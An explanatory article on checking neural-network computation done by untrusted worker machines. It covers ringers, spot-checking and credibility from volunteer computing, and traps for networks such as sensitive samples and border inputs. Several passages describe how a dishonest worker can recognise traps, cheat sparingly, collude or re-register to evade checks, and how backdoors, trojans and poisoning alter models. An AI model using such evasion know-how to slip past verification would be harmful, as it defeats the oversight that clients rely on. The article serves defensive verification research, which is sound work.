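# Known-answer traps, cryptographic commitments and activation-drift checks for neural networks run on untrusted machines

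## Running a neural network on untrusted machines

Large neural networks need more memory than most people's computers have. One way around this is to split a network across many machines owned by strangers. These machines, called workers, each do part of the computation and pass on their results. The client, meaning whoever wants the computation done, usually cannot tell by looking at the results whether they are right. A verifier, who may be the client or someone the client trusts, therefore has to check them.

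Such systems already exist. In *What is Agora?*, Pluralis, a company that trains language models on its community's hardware, lists three public training runs over the internet. The latest, in September 2026, trained a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a short run in which the company Macrocosmos trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 GPUs in five American data centers. Macrocosmos chose those GPUs itself, but it plans to let in untrusted participants later and would then need a way to check their work.

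### Layers, activations and stages

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps called layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of numbers (the weights), applies a simple function and outputs a new list. The weights are what the network has learned, and they stay the same from one request to the next. The lists passed between layers, called activations, change with the input. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own list. In a model the size of GPT-3, that list has 12,288 numbers and takes up 24 kilobytes.

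Sending activations around is therefore cheap, at least for one token at a time. Storing the weights is the expensive part. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, put the memory needs of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, at over 350 gigabytes. Their system, Petals, divides BLOOM's 70 layers among volunteers' machines. Each machine holds a stage, which is a group of consecutive layers, and the client keeps only the parts that turn tokens into numbers and back, less than 3 percent of the weights. With three stages the computation looks like this, where x is the input, y the output and each f is everything that one stage does:

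h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), y = f₃(h₂)

Engineers call the arrangement a pipeline. Fourteen small servers across Europe and North America ran BLOOM this way at about 0.8 tokens per second. A single machine that swaps weights in and out of ordinary memory could reach at most 0.18 tokens per second, so the client has a good reason to use strangers' machines.

Petals recovers well when a server disconnects. The client keeps a copy of the activations it sent to each stage, so it can find another server with the same layers and rebuild the lost state. A server that stays connected but returns wrong numbers is harder to notice than one that disconnects.

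### Prefill and decoding

When someone sends a prompt to a language model, the model first reads the whole prompt in one pass, with all the tokens side by side. This is prefill. Then comes decoding: the model picks a next token, runs that token through every layer, picks another, and so on until the answer is complete. Each worker stores some intermediate values for past tokens, in what engineers call a key-value cache, so that it need not process the entire text again for every new token. (The cache also gives errors a longer life. If one stage sends bad activations, the stages after it store values derived from them and go on using those values.)

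Decoding is slow because every token depends on the one before. In a three-stage pipeline, generating a 500-token answer takes 1,500 transfers, while a single pass over the same 500 tokens takes three. The dependence also wastes hardware inside each machine, which must read all its weights from memory to process one token. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, one type of Google chip must process about 240 tokens at once before arithmetic, rather than memory reading, limits its speed. A long prompt easily has that many tokens, but decoding a single conversation provides only one at a time.

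A verifier who already has the finished text can feed in the prompt and answer together, as one long prefill, and recover every activation in a single pass instead of decoding. In *VeriLLM*, a protocol for checking language models on strangers' machines, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that this takes about 1 percent of the original work. That looks optimistic as a general figure, because their formula sets the ratio equal to the prompt's share of the whole text, which is 1 percent only when the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. Prefill also needs almost as many multiplications as decoding. It is more efficient because it reads the weights once instead of once per token, but a worker decoding for many clients at the same time already spreads those reads over all of them, so the size of the advantage depends on the worker's load.

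### What changes in training

Training changes the weights. Activations flow forward through the stages as before, then the system compares the model's prediction with the right answer and computes a loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. The last stage sends gradients to the stage before it, which sends its own to the stage before that. These gradients measure how much the loss would change if each activation changed slightly. Each worker uses the gradients it receives to adjust its weights.

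A worker in training can thus do harm in both directions, by passing wrong activations forward or wrong gradients back. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that workers in current systems of this kind exchange activations and gradients without verification. In ordinary use a wrong activation spoils one conversation, but in training a wrong gradient alters the model, so the damage lasts longer.

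The amounts of data are larger too. Snewin calculates in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that a model with 7.5 billion parameters, processing a single text of about 4,000 tokens, produces 67 megabytes of uncompressed activations at each boundary between stages. Any check that relies on storing or resending all the activations has to handle this volume.

### What can go wrong

The simplest way for a worker to cheat is to collect payment without doing the work. It can return old results, made-up activations or, as Snewin notes for training, random gradients, which take less computation to produce than correct ones. In the run Snewin describes, which used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, the only verification was a code integrity check, which Snewin calls weak.

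A lazy worker saves effort only in proportion to the work it skips, so one that saves much is easy to catch with random checks. A worker that fakes one task in ten will fail at least one of 50 random checks with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent. Simple checks are enough to detect random numbers returned in place of real results, because such numbers look nothing like the correct ones.

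Substitution, in which the provider runs a different model from the one the client paid for, is harder to detect. The substitute may be a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores its numbers with fewer digits (8 or 4 bits instead of 16, for example) and so needs less memory. Quantization is cheating only if the provider hides it. Petals uses it openly, and when Borzunov and colleagues compared BLOOM at 8 and 16 bits on three standard benchmarks, the average scores were 70.3 and 70.1. With scores that close, a client who looked only at the quality of the answers would not notice the change. The evidence that outsiders can detect quantization from text alone is mixed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of commercial services that offered the same model at different precision. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the results ranged from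 0.67 to 1.00 depending on the model, but the services also belonged to different companies, so precision may not account for all of the difference. A check against substitution has to measure small deviations accurately, because running more crude checks does not help.

A saboteur wants to do damage and does not care about saving effort. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tried two very simple attacks on language models in training, in which one stage either flipped the sign of its activations or replaced its gradients with random noise. They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. With sign flips at an attack rate of 0.7, the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on one dataset rose from 53 to 3,226. At a rate of 0.3 the results were mixed, and some attacked models had lower perplexity than the clean ones, which Lu and colleagues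 attributed to overfitting in the long clean runs. So the finished model's performance does not reliably show whether anyone tampered with it.

Random checks that work well against laziness can fail against sabotage. A saboteur who alters one task in 10,000 has only a 0.5 percent chance of being caught by 50 random checks. Dolatabadi and colleagues also found attacks that ruin training within a few steps, before occasional sampling is likely to detect them. To catch a saboteur, the verifier needs to check nearly all the work and must assume that the saboteur knows how the checks work.

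Machines with honest owners can also return wrong results. Silent data corruption occurs when a hardware fault produces a wrong result without an error message. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that it caused 1.4 percent of unexpected GPU interruptions in the training of Meta's Llama 3 and occurred every week or two in the training of Google's Gemini. Both companies used their own machines, so the problem does not depend on whether a machine's owner is trustworthy. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected such faults and found that some behave like harmless numerical noise, while others make the loss jump or leave lasting errors in the weights. The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some large deviations fade as training goes on, whereas other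 errors bias every later update.

The verifier can test openly for hardware faults because no one is trying to hide them. Faults also call for a different response than cheating does. Altenbernd and Wiesner repaired most of the damage by recomputing the latest training step, which works for a passing fault but not against an owner who will send the same false numbers twice. Banning honest volunteers over a bad memory chip would also make it harder to keep volunteers.

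### Completeness, soundness and attribution

Suppose workers A, B and C hold three consecutive stages. A adds 2, B multiplies by 4 and C subtracts 1. For the input 3, the correct outputs are 5, 20 and 19.

Completeness means that a check accepts honest work with high probability. If B does the work honestly but returns 20.001 instead of 20 because its hardware rounds a little differently, a check that rejects the result lacks completeness. Soundness means that a check rejects dishonest work with high probability, so a sound check should reject B's result if B sends 10 instead of 20. A useful check needs both properties, since a check could be complete just by accepting everything or sound just by rejecting everything.

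Attribution means naming the worker that caused the deviation. When B sends 10, C subtracts 1 and returns 9. A verifier that compares all three results with the correct run finds that B and C are both off by 10, even though C did its step correctly. To clear C, the verifier has to recompute C's stage from the input that C actually received. Attribution is harder in a real network because errors can grow from stage to stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that a small corruption may cross the alarm threshold only several stages later, at an honest worker.

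Having workers check each other can reveal cheating without identifying the cheater. In the scheme of Lu and colleagues, every stage also holds a copy of the previous stage's layers and recomputes its result. Suppose A, B and C run consecutive stages, and C reports that B's result is wrong. B may have cheated, C may be lying, or A may have sent different values to B and C to make B look guilty. Lu and colleagues rule out A by routing all messages through a trusted central server. Assuming only one stage is malicious, their scheme detects every deviation, but it cannot determine whether to exclude B or C.

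In practice, completeness and soundness are probabilities that someone has to measure, and soundness always refers to a particular kind of cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026), for example, is an audit for services that return only text and may secretly answer a share of requests with a cheaper model. With 200 requests per audit, it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a service swapped the model on a tenth of requests, detection depended heavily on the substitute. The audit caught some substitutes every time, but it caught one older model 69 percent of the time through one host and never through another.

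False alarms also become more common as a pipeline adds workers. If a check wrongly flags an honest worker in 1 percent of rounds, and the errors are independent, a pipeline of 16 honest workers will have at least one false alarm in about 15 percent of rounds.

### The cost of replaying everything

The obvious remedy is replay, which means running the whole computation again and comparing the results. This doubles the compute required. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that fully duplicating training would use half of all the machines for checking.

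Checking by replay takes at least two runs. A client who could replay everything on trusted hardware would seldom need untrusted machines, so other workers usually do the second run. Borzunov and colleagues suggest this for Petals, sending the same data through separate chains of servers. But if two untrusted chains disagree, the client knows only that at least one is wrong, and needs a third run to break the tie. If they agree, they may be colluding, or both may be running the same substitute that takes less computation. Paid checkers also have a reason to skip the replay. Most work is honest, so a checker who reports "correct" without replaying it will nearly always be right. Wang and colleagues call this the verifier's dilemma.

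The prefill shortcut makes replaying a language model's ordinary use take less computation than the original run. Replaying training brings no such saving because, as Gschwind explains in *AI*, a model in training already processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, so the original run is as efficient as the replay would be.

The remaining option is to repeat only some of the tasks. If the verifier repeats one task in twenty, the total computation is 1.05C rather than 2C. The worker must not be able to tell beforehand which tasks will be repeated, or it will do those properly and cheat on the rest. The oldest way to hide which tasks will be checked is to mix in tasks whose answers the verifier already knows.

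## Known-answer traps in distributed computing

Volunteer computing projects had to deal with dishonest workers long before neural networks were split across strangers' machines. SETI@home, which searched radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life, divided the search into small tasks and sent them to volunteers' home computers. Some volunteers cheated, even though the only reward was a place in a public ranking. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) describes a modified SETI@home program that did no computation and returned made-up results. The project sent every task to two volunteers and, if their results differed, to a third. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (Goodrich, 2009) reports that, according to the project's director, cheaters were about 1 percent of users and dealing with them took half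 of the project's resources.

A known-answer trap is a planted task whose answer the verifier already knows. If a worker gets a trap wrong, the verifier knows that worker is at fault and needs no third machine to break a tie.

A trap works only if a lazy worker would get its answer wrong. In a search like SETI@home's, the right answer to nearly every task is "nothing found", and Belenkiy and colleagues point out that a worker can guess this and skip the computation. A trap with that answer would not catch such a worker. The verifier therefore needs traps with rare answers, and it has to produce them without doing the whole search itself.

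### Ringers

Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, solved this for one kind of search, inverting a one-way function. They designed their scheme with paid workers in mind. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but the only practical way to get from an output y back to an input x is to try inputs until one of them gives y. Breaking a code by brute force is such a search. The inputs are the possible keys, and the goal is to find the key that turns a known message into a known encrypted text.

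Suppose each worker has to try a million keys. The scheme then works like this:

1. The verifier picks five keys at random from the worker's million and computes f for each. The five outputs are the ringers.
2. It shuffles the ringers together with the real target y and sends the worker all six outputs.
3. The worker tries its million keys and returns every key whose output is on the list.
4. The verifier pays only if the five keys it picked are among those returned.

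The verifier computes f five times, and the worker computes it a million times. Because f is one-way, the worker cannot calculate the five keys from the ringers and has to search for them. If it tries only 80 percent of its range, it has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of finding all five. With 20 ringers, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

The worker must not know how many ringers there are. If it knows there are five, it can stop after finding five keys. The last of five randomly placed keys lies, on average, five-sixths of the way through the range, so the worker could skip a sixth of its work and still pass. With a single ringer, it could skip half. *Sabotage-tolerance and trust management in desktop grid computing* (Domingues, Sousa and Silva, 2007) describes the remedy of adding a random number of bogus outputs to the list. A worker that has found five keys then can't tell whether there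 is a sixth, so it has to search the whole range.

Ringers prove only that a worker did most of its search, which is all that Golle and Mironov promise. A worker that skips 1 percent of its range still finds all five ringers 95 percent of the time. The scheme also works better against laziness than against sabotage. A saboteur that wants to find the real key and withhold it cannot do so safely in its first task, because it does not know which output is the real target. After two tasks it can identify the target, because y is the only output on both lists.

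### Traps for other kinds of work

Ringers work well for key searches because the verifier can produce a rare answer with one computation, but a small change in the task can remove this advantage. *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations* (Szajda, Lawson and Owen, 2003) compares two ways of searching for a key of DES, an old encryption standard. If the verifier has a message and its encrypted version, it can make a ringer by encrypting the same message with a different key. But if it has only the encrypted text, and workers must report any key that turns it into readable language, a ringer would have to be a wrong key that happens to produce readable text. Finding such keys could take more computation than sending every task to two workers.

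Optimization problems have the same difficulty. In the traveling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The verifier cannot find a very good route without solving much of the problem, and a worker that has already found many better routes would recognize a mediocre one as a trap. Szajda and colleagues therefore make traps from the workers' own results. The verifier sends a small share of the tasks to two workers each, keeps the best routes on which both agree, and uses these as traps in the remaining tasks. A 2 percent share of the tasks is virtually certain to contain at least 100 of the 10,000 best routes. This adds about 2 percent to the computation, compared with 100 percent if every task went to two workers, but the job takes about twice as long because the tasks go out in two waves.

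The wording of the task can reveal the traps. Suppose the verifier asks for any route that has one of five listed lengths or is shorter than all of them. The worker can see that the five lengths belong to traps, so it can return those routes and withhold better ones. The verifier can hide the traps by asking for every route below a certain length, but it may then receive more routes than it needs.

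Traps are easier to make for Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by repeating random trials. Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines all its random choices, so repeating a run with the same seed gives the same result. The verifier runs one seed itself, hides it among, say, 19 others, and asks the worker for all 20 results. Making the trap takes the verifier a twentieth of the computation in the task.

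Szajda and colleagues found planted values impractical for sequential tasks, where each step needs the result of the one before. They instead split such tasks into segments, give some segments to two workers, and reassign the workers after each segment. With five workers on four tasks, the verifier can compare two workers' results in every segment. A worker that cheats in each of five segments has a 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, chance of escaping detection, but one that cheats only once has a 60 percent chance. Its false result then becomes the input for the next segment, as a wrong activation would in a pipeline of network stages.

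Domingues and colleagues doubt that ringers can extend to computations in general, because there is no automatic way to produce traps that look real. This is a serious problem for searches, where interesting results are rare by definition. It matters less when every task has an answer that is hard to guess, because any ordinary task can then serve as a trap.

### Spot-checking, blacklists and credibility

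*Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems* (Sarmenta, 2002) describes spot-checking, which uses whole tasks as traps. The verifier obtains the correct results of some tasks in advance, and each time a worker asks for work, the verifier gives it one of these tasks with probability q. If q is 10 percent, the verifier hands out on average 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, tasks for every real one. Voting, in which several workers do the same task and the verifier accepts the most common result, requires each real task to be done at least twice.

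When a worker fails a check, the verifier throws away everything that worker has returned and gives those tasks to others. It also blacklists the worker, so the worker gets no more tasks. A false result is therefore kept only if the worker that sent it never fails a check.

A saboteur that knows these rules will cheat sparingly. Suppose it falsifies a share s of its n tasks. It fails a check on each task with probability qs, so it gets through all n with probability (1 − qs)ⁿ. Cheating more produces more false results but makes them less likely to survive. Its best plan is to send about 1/q false results, which is ten if q is 10 percent. It then escapes about 37 percent of the time, so on average fewer than four false results survive, no matter how many tasks it does.

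Each saboteur can thus do only a fixed amount of damage, which becomes a smaller share of the whole as the workload grows. Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, gives this approximate upper limit for the share of accepted results that are wrong:

(1 / qne) × f / (1 − f)

Here f is the fraction of workers that are saboteurs and e is about 2.718. If a fifth of the workers are saboteurs, each worker does 50 tasks and q is 10 percent, the limit is 1.8 percent. Without checks, it would be 20 percent.

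This depends on keeping blacklisted workers out. If a saboteur can do l tasks, leave and sign up again under a new name, the limit becomes f/(ql). With the same numbers and a new identity every ten tasks, the limit is 20 percent, so the checks achieve nothing. Many volunteer projects identified people by email address, which Domingues and colleagues consider unreliable because anyone can quickly get a new address.

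Blacklisting can also remove honest people whose computers sometimes fail. For *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids*, Kondo, Araujo and colleagues (2006) collected three months of results from about 4,400 volunteers' machines and closely analyzed the 600 or so that had contributed most. About 35 percent of machines returned at least one corrupt result, although the average error rate was only 0.2 percent. Banning all of these machines would have cut the project's valid output by about 40 percent. Banning only the worst tenth of them would have prevented 70 percent of the errors and reduced the output by less than 5 percent.

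A worker that has passed many checks is less likely to be a saboteur, or at least less likely to cheat often. Sarmenta uses this to give each result a credibility, an estimate of the probability that it is correct. Credibility rises with the number of checks the worker has passed and the number of other workers that returned the same result. The verifier sends the task to more workers until a result's credibility reaches a chosen threshold, then accepts that result.

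Suppose again that a fifth of the workers are saboteurs. A result from a new worker has a credibility of 80 percent. Once the worker has passed ten checks, the probability that its next result is false is at most about 0.9 percent, whatever constant rate the saboteurs cheat at. If two such workers independently return the same result, the probability that it is false drops below 1 in 10,000. In simulations with 200 workers, a fifth of them saboteurs, Sarmenta reached an error rate of one in a million at about three times the original computing time, compared with more than 32 times for voting alone.

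### The probability of escape

The number of traps a verifier needs depends on how often the worker cheats. Suppose a worker falsifies a fraction c of its tasks and cannot tell which ones are traps. It then falsifies any given trap with probability c and answers it correctly with probability 1 − c. If there are t traps and the worker treats each one independently, it passes all of them with probability

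(1 − c)ᵗ

The table applies this formula to a batch of 10,000 tasks that includes 100 traps. The last column gives the number of traps needed to catch the worker 99 percent of the time.

| Share falsified (c) | False results in 10,000 tasks | Probability of escaping 100 traps | Traps needed to catch 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.6% | 90 |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90% | about 4,600 |
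| 0.01% | 1 | 99% | about 46,000 |

So a hundred traps are enough to catch a lazy worker, but not a saboteur that needs only ten false results. To catch the saboteur, the verifier would need 4,600 traps, nearly half the batch. In a run of a million tasks, the same 4,600 traps would be less than half a percent of the work, but the saboteur would have returned about 1,000 false results by the end.

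Rare hardware faults are just as hard to catch. Kondo and colleagues wanted no more than one wrong result in 100,000. They calculate that, with a check rate of 10 percent, each worker would first have to process more than 5,300 tasks, which would take 14.5 years at one task a day. Their formula gives about 17,000 tasks for the inputs they list, so spot-checking is even less practical here than they say. Sending every task to two workers doubles the computing work but meets the target from the start, if the machines' errors are independent.

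The formula also assumes that a falsified answer is always wrong. If the worker can guess the right answer with probability g, it fails a trap with probability only c(1 − g). Suppose 99 percent of tasks have the answer "nothing found" and the traps are a random sample of them. A worker that does no work and always reports "nothing found" has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 traps. Belenkiy and colleagues propose that workers also return a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of all their intermediate results. A worker that only guesses the final answer cannot produce the right hash.

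The traps must also look like real tasks, the worker's cheating must not depend on the task, and workers must not pool what they know.

### If workers recognize the traps

A worker that recognizes every trap will always pass, however many there are. If it recognizes 90 of 100 traps, only ten still test it, and at c = 5 percent its chance of escaping detection rises from 0.6 to 60 percent.

Domingues and colleagues note that test tasks often take less computation than real ones, which makes them easy to spot. Sending them separately from the real work makes them even easier to spot, and early versions of SETI@home had this weakness. If the verifier uses the same trap all day, a worker can also detect it by watching for repeated tasks.

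The verifier can avoid repetition by making fresh traps, but it has to compute every answer. A hundred fresh traps for each of 1,000 workers means 100,000 extra computations. For ringers this is trivial, because each takes one evaluation of f. When each trap is a whole task, the verifier may not have enough computing power.

Reusing verified results as traps takes much less computation, because the verifier already has the answers. Past tasks also look real because they were real. Szajda and colleagues add good results to their stock of traps as the job goes on. The verifier should send such a trap only to workers that have not seen the task before, and the stored answer has to be right. In *SERENE* (2024), a system for detecting colluding servers, users keep a random selection of their past tasks for later checks, but they cannot be sure the stored answers are right because they lack the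 computing power to work them out themselves. If a new answer differs from the stored one, the user knows that two groups of servers disagree but not which group is lying. *SERENE* then deletes the stored tasks and starts a separate procedure to find the colluders.

Instead of preparing traps, the verifier can recompute a random sample of real results after they come in, so the worker has no traps to recognize. The worker must not be able to change its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. It can prove that it hasn't changed them by committing to all of them beforehand with a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes.

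### If cheating depends on the task

Suppose a worker falsifies only the tasks of one customer, who accounts for 1 percent of the work. If the traps are a random sample of all tasks, about 1 percent of them will look like that customer's, and the formula still holds with c = 1 percent. If none of the traps look like that customer's tasks, the worker answers them all honestly and is never caught. Traps taken from last month's tasks can also miss a new type of request.

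Drawing traps from current work solves this only for the number of false results. The formula gives every false result the same weight, but a saboteur may need just one if it picks the right task. If the verifier knows which tasks are most sensitive, it can plant extra traps that resemble them.

Workers can also change their behavior over time. A saboteur can do honest work until it has earned high credibility and then start to cheat. If it knows when the batch will end, it can falsify its last few tasks with little to lose. Honest machines change too. Kondo and colleagues found that error rates tended not to be stable over time. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than the credibility calculation suggests, because that calculation assumes a constant error rate. The verifier can keep checking trusted workers and accept their results only after they have passed some later checks.

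### If workers pool what they know

If the verifier gives colluding workers the same trap, they can find it by comparing their tasks, because it is the one they have in common. The Monte Carlo scheme has this flaw because every worker receives the same precomputed seed, while the other seeds must differ for the runs to add new information. The verifier can defend against this by giving each worker different traps, which is easy with ringers but takes a lot of computation with whole tasks.

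Collusion also weakens the penalty for failing a check. One person with ten accounts can send one false result from each. If the verifier catches one account, it discards only that account's results, and the other nine false results remain.

A verifier that cannot create enough traps may send some tasks to two workers instead, but then colluders can agree on the same wrong answer. Goodrich calculates that if 5 percent of workers collude and the verifier sends out both copies at once, the colluders will hold both copies of 0.25 percent of the tasks and can falsify those without risk. Goodrich proposes sending the second copy only after the first answer has arrived, so that the first worker must decide whether to cheat before anyone knows who will get the copy. With 5 percent of workers colluding, copying 53 percent of the tasks then gives the verifier a one-half chance of catching each false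 result. A worker that cheats ten times has about a one in a thousand chance of never being caught.

To make new identities less useful, Goodrich suggests copying every task given to a new worker at first, then gradually lowering the rate to the normal level over about ten tasks. Goodrich also gives a scheme that finds every false result if at most 5 percent of workers cheat. However, it needs six copies of each task, and it fails if some workers do their own tasks honestly but confirm other workers' false answers.

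Workers that collude only for money are easier to stop, because the verifier can make cheating unprofitable, whereas penalties do not deter a saboteur who is willing to pay them. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) found that a very small probability of checking can be enough to deter selfish workers, even when they collude.

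## Known-answer traps for neural networks

A worker that skips its part of a neural network is unlikely to guess the correct output, because each stage produces thousands of numbers per token and they depend on the input. Almost any ordinary request can therefore serve as a trap for such a worker. A worker that runs the computation with slightly altered weights is harder to catch, because the network's final answers will usually still be right.

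### Validator requests

For Petals, Borzunov and colleagues propose the simplest kind of trap. Machines called validators would regularly send random requests of different types to every server and ban any server that answered incorrectly. The validators could also award servers points for running the model and take them back from servers that cheated. The paper leaves this scheme to future work and reports no test of it.

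As with any trap, the validators' requests have to look like ordinary users' requests, or a server could answer the validators correctly and cheat everyone else. VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, also requires that a worker not know whether a request comes from a user or is part of a check.

In a split network, a server that holds layers 21 to 30 receives activations from layer 20, and random numbers would not resemble the activations from a real prompt. To make a trap for this server, the validator therefore has to run a realistic prompt through the first 20 layers to get the input, and then through layers 21 to 30 to get the correct output. If it runs the whole model once and saves the activations at each boundary, it gets a trap for every stage. It can do this run in a single pass, as prefill. But to make the trap look like a conversation, it should then send the answer's tokens to the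 server one at a time, as a user's client would.

Borzunov and colleagues accept that some wrong results will still reach users and count on the validators to eventually expose a bad server. They do not say how far a result may differ from the validator's before it counts as incorrect, even though honest servers with different hardware will return slightly different numbers.

### Sensitive samples

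A client of a hosted model often sees only the final answer, such as the label that an image classifier gives a photograph, and this hides most changes to the weights. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) made 270 altered versions of nine image classifiers, for example by quantizing them or planting a backdoor. The altered versions gave an ordinary image a different label than the original classifier did only 7.1 percent of the time.

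He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, looked for inputs that reveal such changes more often. In their scenario, a customer uploads a trained classifier to a cloud service and wants to know whether the provider still uses the same weights. The customer has the original model and can therefore calculate how its output for any image depends on the weights. If the weights W change by a small amount Δw, the output f for an input x changes by approximately

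(∂f(W, x)/∂W) Δw

The derivative ∂f/∂W is a table of numbers that give the effect of each weight on each output. The customer doesn't know Δw, which is up to the attacker, but can choose an x that makes the derivative large. He and colleagues therefore look for the input v that solves

v = argmaxₓ ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²_F, subject to ‖x − v₀‖ ≤ ε

The quantity to maximize is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the table. The condition keeps v close to a real image v₀ so the provider notices nothing unusual.

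A network with a single weight, y = wx, shows why this works. The derivative of y with respect to w is x, so the output is more sensitive to changes in w when x is larger. If someone changes w from 2 to 2.01, the output rises by 0.01 for x = 1 and by 1 for x = 100.

To make a sensitive sample, He and colleagues start with a real image and calculate how each pixel affects the sensitivity. They adjust the pixels slightly to increase it, clip the values to the range 0 to 255, and repeat. They stop after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image differs too much from the original. They consider only the weights in the last layer, because all the attacks they knew of had to change that layer and the output is most sensitive to it.

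One sample may not be enough to detect a changed weight, because parts of the network can be inactive for a given image. In many networks, a neuron (the unit that computes one activation) outputs zero if its input is negative. The next layer multiplies this zero by a weight, so changing that weight does not affect the output for this image.

He et al. deal with this by choosing samples that activate different neurons. They generate 100 sensitive samples, pick the one that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In one example, ten samples together activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or about 80 percent, so even this set could not detect every change.

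The table shows how often the altered model gave at least one sample a different label when the service returned only its top label.

| Tampering | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in a face classifier | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoning: stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Poisoning: stop signs misread as "speed limit 100" | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
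| Compression from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

A trojan makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses, and poisoning retrains the model on misleading examples. Compression was the hardest change to detect, and detecting it 99.96 percent of the time took ten samples. Ordinary images did much worse. Testing with two of them detected the first kind of poisoning only 10.6 percent of the time.

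These rates are averages over 10,000 repetitions, but each row concerns one attack on one model. Hoque and colleagues tested a version of the method on their 270 altered models, and the label given to a sensitive sample changed only 13 percent of the time. At that average rate, a verifier would need 34 sensitive samples for a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one change, compared with 63 ordinary images. Sensitive samples therefore cut the number of inputs needed by about half, a much smaller advantage than the 2018 results suggest. Hoque and colleagues also prove that the more sensitive a set of inputs is compared with ordinary ones, the easier it is in principle for a provider to recognize them as tests.

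An unaltered network is certain to give the same output for the same input only if the hardware and software also stay the same. A sensitive sample can lie close to the boundary between two labels, where an honest machine's rounding may be enough to change the result. False alarms are therefore possible, although He et al. claim that they cannot happen because an unaltered network's output for a given input never changes.

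### Language models with random answers

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes. An intact model can therefore answer the same prompt in different ways, so a trap that accepts only one answer would produce false alarms.

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, use trap prompts with several acceptable answers. The model's owner records every token that the intact model is likely to produce at certain positions in its answer. Any other token at those positions counts as evidence of tampering. With five prompts, the method detected fine-tuning (further training on new data), compression and backdoors at least 99.2 percent of the time.

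A good trap prompt should react strongly to changed weights, but its answer should be predictable while the weights are intact. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, build both aims into their objective. They look for the prompt x that maximizes

S(x) − λH(x)

H is the entropy of the next token, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and S measures how strongly H depends on the weights. λ sets the balance between the two, and a higher λ gives fewer false alarms but less sensitive prompts. With five prompts, the method detected a very small amount of fine-tuning with up to 98.8 percent accuracy.

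Both methods require the original weights, which most customers of a commercial service do not have. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that does not need them. They search for border inputs, prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. To find them, they send each of many short prompts three times at the lowest temperature. If the answers differ, the prompt is a border input. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.

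Border inputs are sensitive because a low temperature magnifies small differences in score. Suppose two tokens have the same score, so the model picks each half the time, and a tiny change in the weights then raises one score by 0.001. At a temperature of 1, the model picks that token 50.02 percent of the time, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.0001, it picks that token 99.995 percent of the time, and a few queries reveal that the other token has stopped appearing.

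In tests on nine open models, Chauvin and colleagues used five border inputs and queried each three times. Their method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. An hourly check would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of one commercial model. They also found border inputs on about three-quarters of 131 commercial services. When they monitored 53 services for 23 days, eight appeared to change. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for one model to a different one.

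This method uses the service's own earlier behavior as the known answer, so it can show that a model has changed. But if the provider was already running a substitute when monitoring began, the substitute becomes the reference.

All of these methods have to work with very little output, and detection is easier with more. In He and colleagues' tests, a single sample was enough to detect every kind of tampering in the table if the service returned its top three labels instead of one. A verifier that tests one stage of a split network receives thousands of activations, and nearly any change to the weights will move some of them. It therefore has less need for specially sensitive inputs, but it must tell changes to the weights from the rounding differences that an honest machine produces.

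### CheckNet

*CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) checks every real request instead of using planted inputs. The verifier tests whether each output fits its input, using two methods called HashCheck and CrossCheck.

HashCheck uses a fixed random formula to compute a short code, for example 64 bits, from the network's output. A second, small neural network has learned to predict this code from the input alone. The verifier rejects the result if the two codes differ in too many bits. For one image classifier, this check took about 1 percent of the arithmetic of running the full network.

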